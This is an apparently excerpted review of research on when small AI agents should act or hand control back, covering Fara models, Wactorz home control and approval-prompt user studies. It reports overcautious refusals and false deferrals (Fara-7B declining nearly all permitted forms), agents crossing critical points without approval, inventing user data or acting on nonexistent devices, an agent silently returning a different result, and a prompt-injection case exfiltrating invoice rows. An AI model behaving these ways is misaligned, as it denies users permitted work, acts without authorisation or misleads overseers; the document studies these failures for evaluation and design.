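*Fara-7B* describes training runs generated by two larger models, a supervisor and an operator that controlled the browser. After each action, the supervisor judged whether the run had reached a critical point and whether the task was complete. A critical point always ended the run. If the operator tried to stop before the task was complete or a critical point was reached, the supervisor made it continue.

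To end a run, the program disabled every action except stopping. The operator then had to explain why it could not continue, and Fara-7B learned from these explanations. The developers hoped this would help it recognize critical points on sites it had never seen. Fara-7B has no separate action for asking a question, so it ends the run to ask one and leaves the user to reply.

The developers tested this behavior on 23 tasks in copies of popular websites, such as buying an air fryer or booking a table. Fara-7B stopped before the critical point in 19 of them. In two of the other four, it marked emails as read, which is easy to reverse. In another, it liked a post, as the user had asked. In the last and most serious case, it published a post without confirmation.

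The developers call the test small, and with so few tasks, the 95% interval for the stopping rate is about 63% to 93%. Even if the published post is the only real error, the true error rate could be as high as 22%.

The test also can't detect false deferrals. Every task contained a critical point, so an agent that stopped at the first page would have scored 23 out of 23. In a later experiment, Awadallah and colleagues found false deferrals when they gave Fara-7B online forms to complete, along with all the necessary information and permission to submit. It completed none, because it treated nearly every form as a privacy risk. New instructions in the system prompt that explained when it could proceed made no difference.

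A model the researchers trained on form-filling runs completed about 80% of the same forms. Training made this handoff work after an instruction from the harness had failed to do so.

### Eight kinds of critical point

Fara1.5 can continue past a critical point once it has what it needs. Awadallah and colleagues based its training on the eight types of request introduced earlier, which depend on permission, task details and personal data. The table gives a shortened example of each.

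| Example request | Permission | Task details | Personal data | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Book me a flight" | No | No | No | Ask for the required information on each page, then for permission |
| "Book the standard room for these dates" | No | Yes | No | Fill in what it knows, ask for missing fields, then for permission |
| "Sign me up. Here are my name, email and phone number" | No | No | Yes | Fill in what it knows, ask for missing fields, then for permission |
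| "Register me for this workshop. Here are my details" | No | Yes | Yes | Fill in everything, then ask for permission |
| "Book me a flight. You may submit the purchase" | Yes | No | No | Fill in what it knows, ask for missing fields, then submit |
| "Register me for this workshop. Submit when complete" | Yes | Yes | No | Fill in what it knows on every page, then submit |
| "Sign me up. Here are my name and email. You can submit it" | Yes | No | Yes | Fill in what it knows, ask for missing fields, then submit |
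| "Fill out this form with my details and this topic. Submit it" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fill in everything and submit without pausing |

Under this scheme, asking for a booking does not count as permission to submit it. The user has to authorise the final step explicitly. This protects users who only wanted to see the options, but it means that a plain request to buy something always leads to at least one question. (How people respond to repeated approval requests comes up under the user studies.)

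As written, the expected behavior for the workshop request without personal data does not include asking the user anything. But the scheme's general rule requires the agent to consult the user whenever a condition is unmet, so it should presumably ask for a name or an email address if the form requires one.

In one form-filling run, a user asks the agent to submit a performance review of a colleague and specifies all the ratings. The form also requires a comment on what the colleague could do better, which the user has not supplied. The agent fills in the ratings and asks for the comment. It enters the reply word for word, then submits the form without asking again, because it already has permission.

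Most of Fara1.5's training data came from GPT-5.4, which attempted tasks while another model played the user. A run entered the training data only if it passed three verifiers, each covering a different fault:

- The first checked whether the agent had done the task correctly.
- The second rated efficiency from 1 to 5 and rejected anything below 4.
- The third checked the agent's behavior at critical points.

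In the third verifier, a language model read the request, checked screenshots of the pages the agent had used to identify the required fields, and assigned the request to one of the eight types. The verifier then compared the agent's actions with the behavior expected for that type and rejected any run that had crossed a critical point without approval. The other two verifiers can't replace this one, because an agent that invents a phone number and submits a form may still complete the task quickly and with the correct final state.

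The paper gives no error rate for the critical-point verifier. In the earlier *Fara-7B* work, the verifiers' overall judgments of success matched human judgments 83.3% of the time. A similar error rate here would leave some bad examples in the training data.

Live websites could not supply every type of example. While GPT-5.4 worked on them, a separate check screened each question it asked the simulated user. The program discarded the run if the question concerned something like a real login, payment, message or final booking step. The examples of receiving permission and then acting on it must therefore come mostly from two other sources.

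One source was a set of six simulated sites, including an email service, a calendar and a marketplace, whose databases the researchers could reset after each run. The other was 133 real online forms, which produced 8,505 accepted runs. The agent asked the user at least one question in 71% of these runs. This gives the model many examples of asking, but from a narrow range of sites, so it may be harder for the model to judge when to ask on an unfamiliar checkout page.

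### Success rates in the browser

The main results come from three benchmarks on live websites. Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 popular sites. WebTailBench v1.5 covers longer and less common tasks, such as applying for a job or comparing prices between shops. It measures process success, which requires the correct steps up to any critical point, and outcome success, which also requires the correct final result. The table shows the average of three runs for each Fara model and includes GPT-5.4, which produced the training data, for comparison.

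| Model | Online-Mind2Web | WebVoyager | WebTailBench process | WebTailBench outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fara-7B | 34.1% | 73.5% | 48.8% | 24.1% |
| Fara1.5-4B | 57.3% | 80.8% | 60.3% | 27.4% |
| Fara1.5-9B | 63.4% | 86.6% | 64.5% | 32.3% |
| Fara1.5-27B | 72.3% | 89.3% | 72.9% | 40.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.4% | 93.4% | 79.6% | 57.4% |

The launch post's figure of more than 90% for the largest model on Online-Mind2Web is almost certainly a mistake. The paper reports 72.3%, with a margin of error of 3.8 points, and treats GPT-5.4's 83.4% as an approximate upper limit for a model trained this way. The chart in the Microsoft Research post shows 63% for the 9-billion-parameter model, which matches the paper, and has no bar for the 27-billion one. The 90% figure may be a mix-up with WebVoyager, where the largest model scored 89.3%.

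All three Fara1.5 models had the same training data, so comparing them isolates the effect of size. Going from 4 to 27 billion parameters added 15 points on Online-Mind2Web. But the 4-billion-parameter model beat the older Fara-7B by 23 points, so a better starting model and better data made more difference than size.

These scores come from language models acting as judges, which can score too high. People who checked Fara-7B's work on WebVoyager put its accuracy at 62%, compared with 73.5% from the automated judge. The Fara1.5 paper reports no similar human check.

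On WebTailBench, the 9-billion-parameter model took the right steps in 64.5% of runs but reached the right result in 32.3%. In one example, a user asked for five chemistry jobs in Madison, Wisconsin. The model searched the right site and returned five listings, but one was in the nearby town of Verona. The run scored 0.94 out of 1 for process but failed on outcome.

Errors like this matter more when another model relies on the answer. MagenticBrain would receive the five listings as text. If the text left out the towns, MagenticBrain could not find the mistake without delegating again.

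Such mistakes seem to be common in Fara1.5's failures. Awadallah and colleagues had a language model classify the errors in each run. On WebTailBench, 49.9% of the 9-billion-parameter model's runs contained a statement that contradicted the evidence on the screen, compared with 19.2% for GPT-5.4. These percentages appear to cover only runs that contained some error, so they don't measure how often such statements occur across all runs. On WebVoyager, the same analysis found incomplete work in 72.2% of GPT-5.4's runs, although GPT-5.4 succeeded on 93.4% of the tasks.

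The browser model's success rate also limits what the pair can do. Suppose MagenticBrain makes no mistakes and each browser subtask is as hard as an Online-Mind2Web task. With the 9-billion-parameter browser model, a job with one subtask would succeed about 63% of the time, and a job with two independent subtasks and no retries would succeed about 40% of the time. In practice, a subtask may be easier than a whole benchmark task, and the harness can retry failed subtasks.

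Very short runs tended to fail because the model answered too early. Many other failed runs continued until they reached the 100-step limit, which was most common with the smaller models. If an orchestrator is waiting for a result from a browser model that is stuck, it can't continue either unless the harness intervenes.

The 9-billion-parameter Fara1.5 model completed 71.8% of new tasks in the six simulated sites, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, Fara-7B, and 79.4% for GPT-5.4. Some of these tasks require irreversible actions, which Fara-7B had learned to avoid. However, Fara1.5 had trained on the same sites, so the result doesn't show how well it would handle logins and submissions elsewhere.

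A separate experiment suggests that some skills do transfer. Training a 9-billion-parameter model on copies of four websites raised its success rate on the real sites from 73.4% to 83.4%. The tasks were ordinary browsing, though, and the experiment did not measure whether the model paused when it should.

### What the scores leave out about asking

No users were available during the benchmark runs. Whenever Fara1.5 asked a question, the evaluation harness sent the same canned reply, which told the model to continue without making anything up or crossing a critical point. The scores therefore reveal very little about whether it asks at the right time:

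| What the model does | What would happen with a user | What happens in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for a missing detail | The user supplies it | The model gets no information |
| Asks something the user has already answered | The user loses time and patience | The model loses a step |
| Asks for permission to submit | The user approves or refuses | The reply tells it not to cross the critical point |

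The WebTailBench judge counts a stop at a critical point as a success if the task can't properly continue without information that the agent lacks. This is fairer than the original version of the benchmark, which penalised agents for refusing to invent personal details. But the judge gives no credit for asking, so a model that asks a clear question can get the same score as one that just stops.

The canned reply might help, because it reminds the model of the rules in the middle of a task. In Rodionov's experiments, a scripted reply with no new information often improved results. GPT-5.4 and the other general-purpose models had no option to ask questions, so they never received this reminder. Its effect is unknown and may be small.

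Awadallah and colleagues repeated the earlier test of stopping at critical points. They report that all three sizes of Fara1.5 stopped at a rate "in line with Fara-7B", but give no figures. If they used the same 23 tasks, even a fairly large difference between the models would be hard to detect. The test would still be unable to penalise unnecessary stops.

The form-filling test has the opposite weakness, because the reported result covers only forms for which the user has given all the information and permission to submit. An agent that never asked anything could get a perfect score. The test shows that training can remove most of Fara-7B's false deferrals, but not that the new model still asks when something is missing. It also doesn't show whether the remaining 20% of failures came from needless questions or from mistakes in the forms. The paper reports the result for "a model trained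 on this data" and does not give separate scores for the three released versions.

The error analysis offers a little more evidence. On WebTailBench, the judge found that the 4-billion-parameter model crossed a critical point without permission in 3.0% of runs, the 9-billion model in 2.8%, the 27-billion model in 0.7% and GPT-5.4 in 0.3%. The judge found claims of impossible actions or invented user information, such as a made-up phone number, in 6.6%, 3.9%, 2.3% and 0.2% of their runs, respectively.

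Larger models thus seem to make fewer of these errors, but the percentages don't measure how often models behave unsafely, because they again appear to cover only runs with errors, and many tasks never reach a critical point. The canned reply also affects the percentages. Its warning not to cross a critical point could prevent some violations, but it leaves out the information a user would have supplied, which could lead the model to invent it.

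Microsoft already has most of what it would need for a direct test. Its form data include 426 held-out runs, cover all eight types of request, and come with a simulated user who can answer questions. For each type, Microsoft could measure how often the model acted when it should have asked and how often it asked when it should have acted. It would also need to check what the model did after the user answered, since Qwen3-8B often failed to make a call even after the user had approved it.

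### A delegation layer that lowered a score

A developer who publishes as jalemieux reported in April 2026 that delegation had made a small model worse. The model was Gemma 4 26B, quantized to about 4 bits per parameter and running on a computer without a graphics card. In the first version of the harness, it called tools directly and completed 21 of 24 test prompts. In a later version, it had only one tool, `delegate`, which passed work to one of four specialists (files, system commands, the web and scheduling). The same model also served as all four specialists, and this version completed 19 prompts.

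A difference of two prompts, with one run of each version, could easily be due to chance. Some failures also came from the test's limits on tool calls, which the developer had set for direct use. Delegation reaches those limits sooner because the request to the specialist is itself a call. According to the report, delegation does not hurt a large model's performance, but the only score given for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (23 of 24) comes from a third version of the harness, which isn't enough to show how delegation affects Sonnet.

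The logs are more informative than the scores. In one test, the user asked for a one-sentence summary of a file. The orchestrator told the specialist to read the file and return its content, but didn't ask for a summary. It then delegated the same job twice more before answering. When the model had direct access to the tools, it read the file once.

Another prompt asked for the most important design decision in each of three files. The orchestrator again left out the question and only asked the specialist to read the files. The specialist had instructions to report what it had done in under 100 words, so it replied that it had read them. The harness also truncated returned results to 200 characters, so a fuller answer might have been cut off anyway. The orchestrator told the user that it couldn't see the contents, tried twice more and ran out of calls. Without delegation, this prompt had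 failed because the files did not fit in the model's 8,192-token context window, a problem that delegation is supposed to solve.

In a third case, the specialist had already finished, but the orchestrator asked the user to wait for it or supply the file list themselves. A poor handoff between the models caused this false deferral.

MagenticLite may not have the same problems, because MagenticBrain was trained on complete handoffs in the harness it would run in, while Gemma had no special training in delegation. But MagenticLite also shortens its models' input, and Microsoft has not published a test of how much information is kept when one model hands off to another.

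The developer's main fix was to add a required `intent` field to the delegation tool. For the first example, the new call would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "name": "delegate",
  "arguments": {
    "agent": "files",
    "task": "Read context/identity.md",
    "intent": "Summarize the file in one sentence"
  }
}
```

The developer also told the specialists to return what the intent asked for instead of a status report. Both prompts described above then worked when the developer reran them, but the report doesn't include a new run of all 24. The field makes the orchestrator less likely to leave out the user's goal, but the orchestrator can still write down the wrong goal.

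## A deployed system measured call by call

The developer's Gemma harness used one model for every job, and a single score couldn't show which job the model did badly. Kasnesis and colleagues scored each job separately in Wactorz, an open-source agent framework already running in a home and an office. It controls lights, locks, heating and other devices through Home Assistant, a home-automation platform. Wactorz doesn't operate a screen, and a typical command needs only two model calls, so the study doesn't show how well models read web pages or handle long runs.

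But the handoff problem is the same. The harness gives the model a request and a list of what is available, and the model must either return a call or hand control back without acting. A false action, such as unlocking a door at night, can also be as hard to undo as a payment.

### What happens to a request

Wactorz makes five kinds of model call:

| Kind of call | What the model returns | Test cases |
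|---|---|---|
| Intent | One of four labels, which decides what part of the system handles the request | 36 |
| Home Assistant action | A label such as "create automation" or "list devices" | 28 |
| Device control | A list of commands for particular devices, or an empty list | 116 |
| Planning | A specification of the agents that will carry out a standing rule | 50 |
| Code generation | The Python code for one of those agents | 50 |

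If a user types "turn off the TV", the intent call should label it as immediate device control. (If that call takes more than 60 seconds, the framework treats the message as conversation.) The device-control prompt then gives the model the request and the identifier of every device in the building. If there is a TV, the model should reply with something like this:

```json
[{"domain": "media_player",
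  "service": "turn_off",
  "entity_id": "media_player.living_room_tv"}]
```

If there is no TV, the model should reply with `[]`. The framework runs whatever commands the model returns and reports the result. The sequence in Wactorz's documentation has no step where the user approves a command.

The prompt also tells the model to return an empty list when a request is ambiguous. The harness therefore can't distinguish a request for a missing TV from one that could mean either of two lamps, and the model can't ask which lamp the user meant. *AdaHome* (Lim, Li and Stein, 2026) describes a home assistant that does hand ambiguous requests back to the user. A small model classifies each request as direct, indirect or ambiguous, and if it is ambiguous, the harness shows the user its plan before acting. But if the model classifies an ambiguous request as direct, the user never sees the plan.

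Of the 116 device-control cases, 77 are valid and 39 are impossible. Twenty of the impossible cases name a device the site lacks, 12 use a plausible name for an absent device, and 7 name a device that only the other site has. The model's commands must match the expected set exactly, so turning on one extra light counts as a failure. Kasnesis and colleagues used the system's own prompts for the first three kinds of call and shortened versions for planning and code generation.

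### Accuracy by kind of call

The study tested seven local models and two hosted models, which run on a provider's servers. Each model handled every case once, for a total of 2,520 calls.

| Model | Intent | Device control | Planning | Code generation | All 280 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 50.0% | 33.6% | 8.0% | 24.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 61.1% | 62.1% | 30.0% | 36.0% | 53.2% |
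| Qwen3.5 4B | 91.7% | 50.9% | 52.0% | 38.0% | 58.2% |
| Gemma4 E2B | 83.3% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 34.0% | 57.1% |
| Gemma4 E4B | 91.7% | 81.9% | 50.0% | 80.0% | 78.6% |
| Gemma4 12B | 86.1% | 95.7% | 76.0% | 84.0% | 88.2% |
| Gemma4 26B | 91.7% | 94.8% | 88.0% | 80.0% | 90.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (hosted) | 80.6% | 93.1% | 82.0% | 94.0% | 89.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (hosted) | 94.4% | 99.1% | 84.0% | 100.0% | 95.4% |

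Larger models usually did better, but not always. Qwen3.5 2B scored 62.1% at device control, while the 4B model from the same family scored 50.9%. The 4B model was far better at intent, so a developer who chose it for its intent score would have gotten worse device control. Gemma4 12B also beat the 26B model at code generation, though only by two cases out of 50.

The comparison between model families is less controlled. Every local model ran at about 4 bits per parameter, but Google trained the Gemma models to tolerate this low precision, while the Qwen models were compressed only after training. This difference in training may explain some of Gemma's lead.

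Kasnesis and colleagues compared the local model, Gemma4 26B, with the hosted models case by case. The gap was statistically significant only for code generation, against both Sonnet (*p* = 0.002) and the cheaper Haiku (*p* = 0.039). For device control, Gemma and Sonnet differed on five cases, and Sonnet was right on all five (*p* = 0.062), so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that Gemma is as good.

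Gemma's code failed mostly where Wactorz has its own unusual rules, such as functions that the program must not wait for even though they look as if it should. Gemma already matched both hosted models on tasks closer to ordinary Python, such as publishing a message.

### Acting on absent devices and ignoring present ones

Separating valid requests from impossible ones shows why the 2B model beat the 4B model. Some of these counts come from combining the study's percentages.

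| Model | Acted on an impossible request (of 39) | Carried out a valid request correctly (of 77) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 26 | 59 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0 | 20 |
| Gemma4 E2B | 34 | 60 |
| Gemma4 12B | 1 or 2 | 73 or 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 76 |

Gemma4 E2B acted on 87.2% of the requests for absent devices, and Qwen3.5 2B on 66.7%. These are false actions, such as turning off a light when someone asks for the TV. Qwen3.5 4B made the opposite error. It returned an empty list for 56 of the 77 valid requests (72.7%), although it was right on 20 of the 21 it answered.

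The 0.8-billion-parameter model returned an empty list every time. It wrote a different answer for each of the 50 code-generation cases, so the problem was specific to device control. The researchers can't tell whether the cause was the long device list or the need to copy an exact identifier.

A single accuracy figure combines the two errors, so it depends on the share of impossible requests in the test. Here that share was a third, which is probably far higher than in a real home. If it were 5%, Qwen3.5 2B would get about 74% of requests right and the 4B model about 30%. But the 2B model would still act on an absent-device request about once in every 30 requests, which is too often for a system that controls a lock.

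The error rate can also differ between sites. At one site, Qwen3.5 2B acted on all 12 requests that used a near-miss name or named a device neither site had. At the other, it correctly declined 9 of 12 such requests. The groups are small and the requests weren't identical, but the difference is a reason to test a model on the user's own device list.

Older small models almost always acted when they should have refused. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested models on valid and invalid requests in 100 simulated homes. Llama 3 8B carried out 47.1% of valid single-device requests but rejected only 0.6% of invalid ones. With four worked examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-32B rejected 69.3% of the invalid requests, while Qwen2.5-72B rejected only 35.8%.

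The same model can be too cautious in one system and too ready to act in another. *Trail* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) also tested Qwen3.5-4B on home control, using the *HomeBench* prompt. The model should have refused requests when the home's records didn't show whether the device could do what the user asked, but it gave the right answer only 12.5% of the time. In Wactorz it was far too cautious, though the kinds of request and the prompts were different. The Wactorz prompt includes a warning that acting on the wrong device is "far worse than doing nothing", which may have encouraged the empty lists.

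Rewording the prompt to prevent unnecessary tool calls may also make the model skip necessary ones. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), instructions that discouraged tool use also reduced calls on hard tasks that needed a tool. Adjusting the model itself looks more promising. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) reports that six models from the Qwen3.5, Gemma-3 and Ministral-3 families were biased toward calling a tool regardless of the request. Measuring this bias and cancelling it inside the model made five of the six 4 to 17 points more accurate on requests that needed no call, with little effect on requests that did.

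### Why a list of valid devices is not enough

Kasnesis and colleagues counted existing outputs and found that restricting output to real devices would still have allowed 53 of the 70 commands that models issued in response to impossible requests. They did not run any model with this restriction in place.

In the other 17, the model had named a device that didn't exist. With the restriction, it would have had to choose a real device or return an empty list. A model that has already decided to act may well choose a real one, which would turn a harmless error into a harmful one.

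At least 60 of the 70 commands came from Gemma4 E2B and Qwen3.5 2B, so the count mainly describes those two models. The researchers attribute the substitutions to requests that named the other site's devices, but by their breakdown only 7 of the 39 impossible requests named any. A simpler explanation is that a building with many devices nearly always contains a plausible substitute.

Experiments that did restrict the output had similar results. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), restricting the output to valid function names eliminated invented ones, but without reasoning first, a 1.5-billion-parameter model still chose the wrong valid function 24.5% of the time, and a 7-billion-parameter model did so 9.5% of the time. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-3B's score for declining correctly fell from 83.6% to 60.9% when its output was restricted, even though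 the permitted answers included "None".

Lee's restriction turned 698 wrong answers into correct refusals, but 545 of those answers had been unreadable, so the restriction mostly fixed the model's output rather than its judgment.

*Trail* combines a list of valid choices with a way to refuse. The model picks a room, then a device in that room, then an operation, and "none" is among the options each time. The harness follows the most likely real option at each level and multiplies the three probabilities:

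confidence = *p*(room) × *p*(device | room) × *p*(operation | room, device).

The harness refuses to act if the result is below 0.27. Suppose a user asks for a living-room fan that doesn't exist. The model might give the living room a probability of 0.95 but the most likely real device only 0.2, because most of the remaining probability goes to "none". Even if the operation gets 0.99, the confidence is about 0.19, so the harness does nothing.

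*Trail* scored 88.5% on the requests where Qwen3.5-4B scored 12.5% with a prompt. It uses a model built on Qwen3.5-4B and trained for such choices. A version of Qwen3.5-4B that Masood and colleagues fine-tuned to write commands directly scored only 24.5%, so training on home control alone was not enough. That version slightly outperformed *Trail* on ordinary requests in familiar homes (89.7% to 86.2%). The published scores combine valid and invalid requests, so they don't show how many valid requests *Trail* refused.

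### One model for each kind of call

Kasnesis and colleagues used their results to assign a model to each kind of call. Qwen3.5 4B handled intent, Gemma4 E4B classified Home Assistant actions, and Gemma4 12B controlled devices. Planning and code generation could go to either a local or a hosted model.

| Assignment | Accuracy on the 280 cases | Hosted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 for everything | 95.4% | $12.13 |
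| Sonnet 5 for planning and code, local models for the rest | 93.9% | $2.15 |
| Haiku 4.5 for planning and code, local models for the rest | 92.5% | $0.56 |
| Best local model for each kind of call | 91.8% | $0 |
| Gemma4 26B for everything | 90.7% | $0 |

This method chooses the model by the type of call the framework is about to make, so unlike the per-step escalation described earlier, it doesn't require an estimate of difficulty while the agent runs. However, a hard request for device control still goes to the small model. A wrong intent label also still sends the request to the wrong part of the system, whichever models are in use.

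The savings are large because the most expensive calls were not the hardest. Device control accounted for 81% of Sonnet's cost because the prompts contained the full device list and averaged about 28,000 tokens. A 12-billion-parameter local model got 95.7% of the device-control calls right.

Planning may not need a hosted model either. Gemma4 26B scored higher than Sonnet at planning, so using a hosted model only for code generation would have given 94.6% accuracy for $0.42. That setup would have gotten two more cases right than hosting both planning and code generation, a difference that could easily be chance. All of these totals are slightly optimistic because the researchers chose the models and measured the combinations on the same cases.

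Local calls are free only after someone has bought the hardware, and they can be slow. The researchers used an NVIDIA DGX Spark, a desktop machine with 128 gigabytes of memory. Gemma4 12B took 14 seconds on average to answer a device-control request, Gemma4 26B took 10, and Sonnet took 3.2. Many people would find 14 seconds too long to wait for a light to turn on. Sending the model only the relevant part of the device list might help, but the study didn't vary the list's length.

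Other systems also divide work by type. According to *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), the coding agents Aider and OpenCode assign models by role, and Codex has a separate model to check the safety of tool calls. A harness can also skip the model for easy requests. Home Assistant's *Create a personality with AI* describes a setting that tries the built-in command matcher first and uses a language model only for requests the matcher can't handle.

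### The live test

The researchers then sent 46 requests to the running system at one installation, under three assignments of models. A person judged each result. To pass, the system had to do what the user asked, affect nothing else and make no untrue claim in its reply.

| | Everything hosted | Only planning and code hosted | Everything local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct commands | 25 of 26 | 24 of 26 | 24 of 26 |
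| Scheduled or conditional rules | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| All requests | 40 of 46 | 39 of 46 | 36 of 46 |
| Without three cases that the framework limited | 39 of 43 | 39 of 43 | 35 of 43 |
| Hosted cost | $2.47 | $0.70 | $0 |

Using hosted models only for planning and code generation matched using them for everything, at 28% of the cost. With everything local, the system completed four fewer requests. The live test alone is weak evidence of a real loss, since even four losses and no gains would give *p* = 0.125. The large gap in the code-generation benchmark makes a real loss more believable.

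Kasnesis and colleagues note that moving device control to a local model led to one fewer success in 26 cases, a drop of about 4 points, as predicted from the benchmark. A difference of one case is too small to confirm the prediction, but it suggests that nothing went badly wrong when the local model controlled real devices.

The evidence has other limits. The live test covered one site, and its single rater knew which assignment had produced each result. Each case ran only once in both the benchmark and the live test, so pass^k is unknown. The researchers corrected some of the benchmark's answers after seeing the models' outputs, but the changes favoured the hosted model, which worked against their conclusion.

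The hosted model also made some false actions and false deferrals. When a user asked for the living-room lights to go off in two minutes, Sonnet treated the request as conversation and did nothing. Another user asked for the lights to come on when the living-room door opened, and the system switched on every light in the house. There was no door sensor, which the system correctly reported under both assignments that used local models for device control.

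The benchmark contained a hint of this problem. When a site couldn't support the rule a user wanted, Sonnet correctly declined to plan it in only one of five cases, compared with four of five for Gemma4 26B. (The paper's text puts Sonnet's error rate at 20%, but its detailed results show that 20% was the success rate.)

### Failures that came from the framework

Three of the 46 live cases ran into problems that changing the model could not reliably fix. Two needed an agent to count or average recent sensor readings. Wactorz has a function for this, `agent.window()`, but each call returned a new, empty window, so an agent that called it on every pass always read zero. The benchmark couldn't detect this because it checked only that code compiled and defined the required functions. By that measure, Sonnet had scored 100% on tasks with this function.

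An example in Wactorz's documentation creates the window once, when the agent starts, and reuses it in later passes, which should avoid the problem. The benchmark's shortened prompt has an instruction not to wait for the function, but none to create the window only once. Adding a line to the prompt or changing the function could prevent the error.

In the third case, an agent that was supposed to use a language model could not reach one and produced a statistical summary instead. This is a failed handoff in the framework's own code, because the agent gave the user a different result from the one requested without reporting the problem.

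The framework also removed some work from the models. In the live test, Wactorz matched several requests to ready-made agents in its catalogue and started those instead of generating code, so the choice of code-writing model made no difference for these requests.

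## User studies and security analyses of returning control

Some agents, unlike Wactorz, pause for the user's approval before certain actions. The model, a fixed rule in the harness, or the user can decide when to pause. Microsoft trained the Fara models to make this decision themselves, pausing at critical points.

### Who decides when to ask

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three ways of making this decision. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised the same simulated agent through a scripted day of 18 actions. The tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

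One group approved or refused every action. For another group, Claude Sonnet 5 reviewed the actions in advance, allowing eight to run and referring ten to the user. The last group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| | User approves every action | Model reviews first | User sets standing rules |
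|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

Standing rules gave the weakest protection, mainly because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group, only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The difference between this group and the group asked to approve every action was statistically significant, but the difference from the model-review group was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

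The reviewing model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, and nearly half of them ran only because users approved them. If the harness had blocked every referred action, it would have stopped all seven, but also three actions that the tasks required.

Some of these approvals may have been sensible. For example, between 84% and 100% of the participants who were asked let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travelers would welcome. Participants also had nothing real at stake. They reported a high degree of control in all three groups, so a user's sense of control is poor evidence that the user is protected.

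### When to check a long task

Approval requests concern single actions, but an agent can also go wrong through a series of harmless-looking steps. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) studied how often users should check an agent's work in progress. They first watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks each. When a result looked wrong, people usually went back to the beginning, inspected each step until they found the error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

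The researchers turned this pattern into a formula for the user's time. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task correctly is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P*(no error) *V*(*j*) + Σ<sub>*m*</sub> *P*(first error at *m*) [(*m* − *i*)*d* + *k* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*r* + *V*(*m* − 1)],

where *m* runs from *i* + 1 to *j*. Here *c* is the time for a check, *d* the time to inspect one step, *k* the time to explain the correction and *r* the time for the agent to redo one step. *V*(*j*) is the shortest expected time from step *j* to the end. If every step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no error is *p*<sup>*j*−*i*</sup> and the chance that the first error comes at step *m* is *p*<sup>*m*−*i*−1</sup>(1 − *p*).

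Checking less often incurs *c* fewer times, but when something goes wrong, the user has more steps to inspect and the agent has more to redo. A program finds the best schedule of checks by working backward from the last step, where the user always checks. A less reliable model generally needs more frequent checks.

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule with 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Everyone did each kind of task once with the scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end, which the researchers describe as the usual practice.

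Scheduled checks cut the average time people took to repair errors from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The reduction was about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but late errors took 4.5% longer. Although 81% of participants thought the checks reduced errors, the study didn't measure whether people left fewer errors behind.

The average saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The main comparison appears to include only runs with an error, but the success rates given to the program imply that about a third of runs would have none. In those runs, extra checks only add time. The study also had no group with checks at regular intervals, so it can't show how much the formula itself contributed.

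The formula counts only time, so a wrong payment counts the same as any other mistake that takes as long to redo. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

### Approval fatigue

Mandatory checks protect the user only if the user reads them. Someone who uses an agent such as Fara1.5 all day may see many. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully.

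*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make the action's effect clear, for example because it showed only a command to run a script. Some cases had both problems.

These figures come from people's own accounts and from cases that ended badly, so they don't show how quickly attention declines. In Yan's study, the group that answered the most requests approved the smallest share of unrequested actions, but 18 requests in a session of about 11 minutes may be too few to cause fatigue.

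*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than greater trust. A harness that widens an agent's permissions because the user keeps clicking "yes" could therefore be responding to inattention.

One remedy is to let each answer apply to more actions. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that offers limited permissions, such as sending emails only to addresses at one company. Users granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with this system as with ordinary prompts. Another remedy is to ask the user only when an action would leave a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes can do little harm. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists Codex among the harnesses that do this.

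The content of the approval request also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. A request that shows only the next action looks harmless because the recipient and the tool are both permitted.

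The researchers had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, with one of four displays.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
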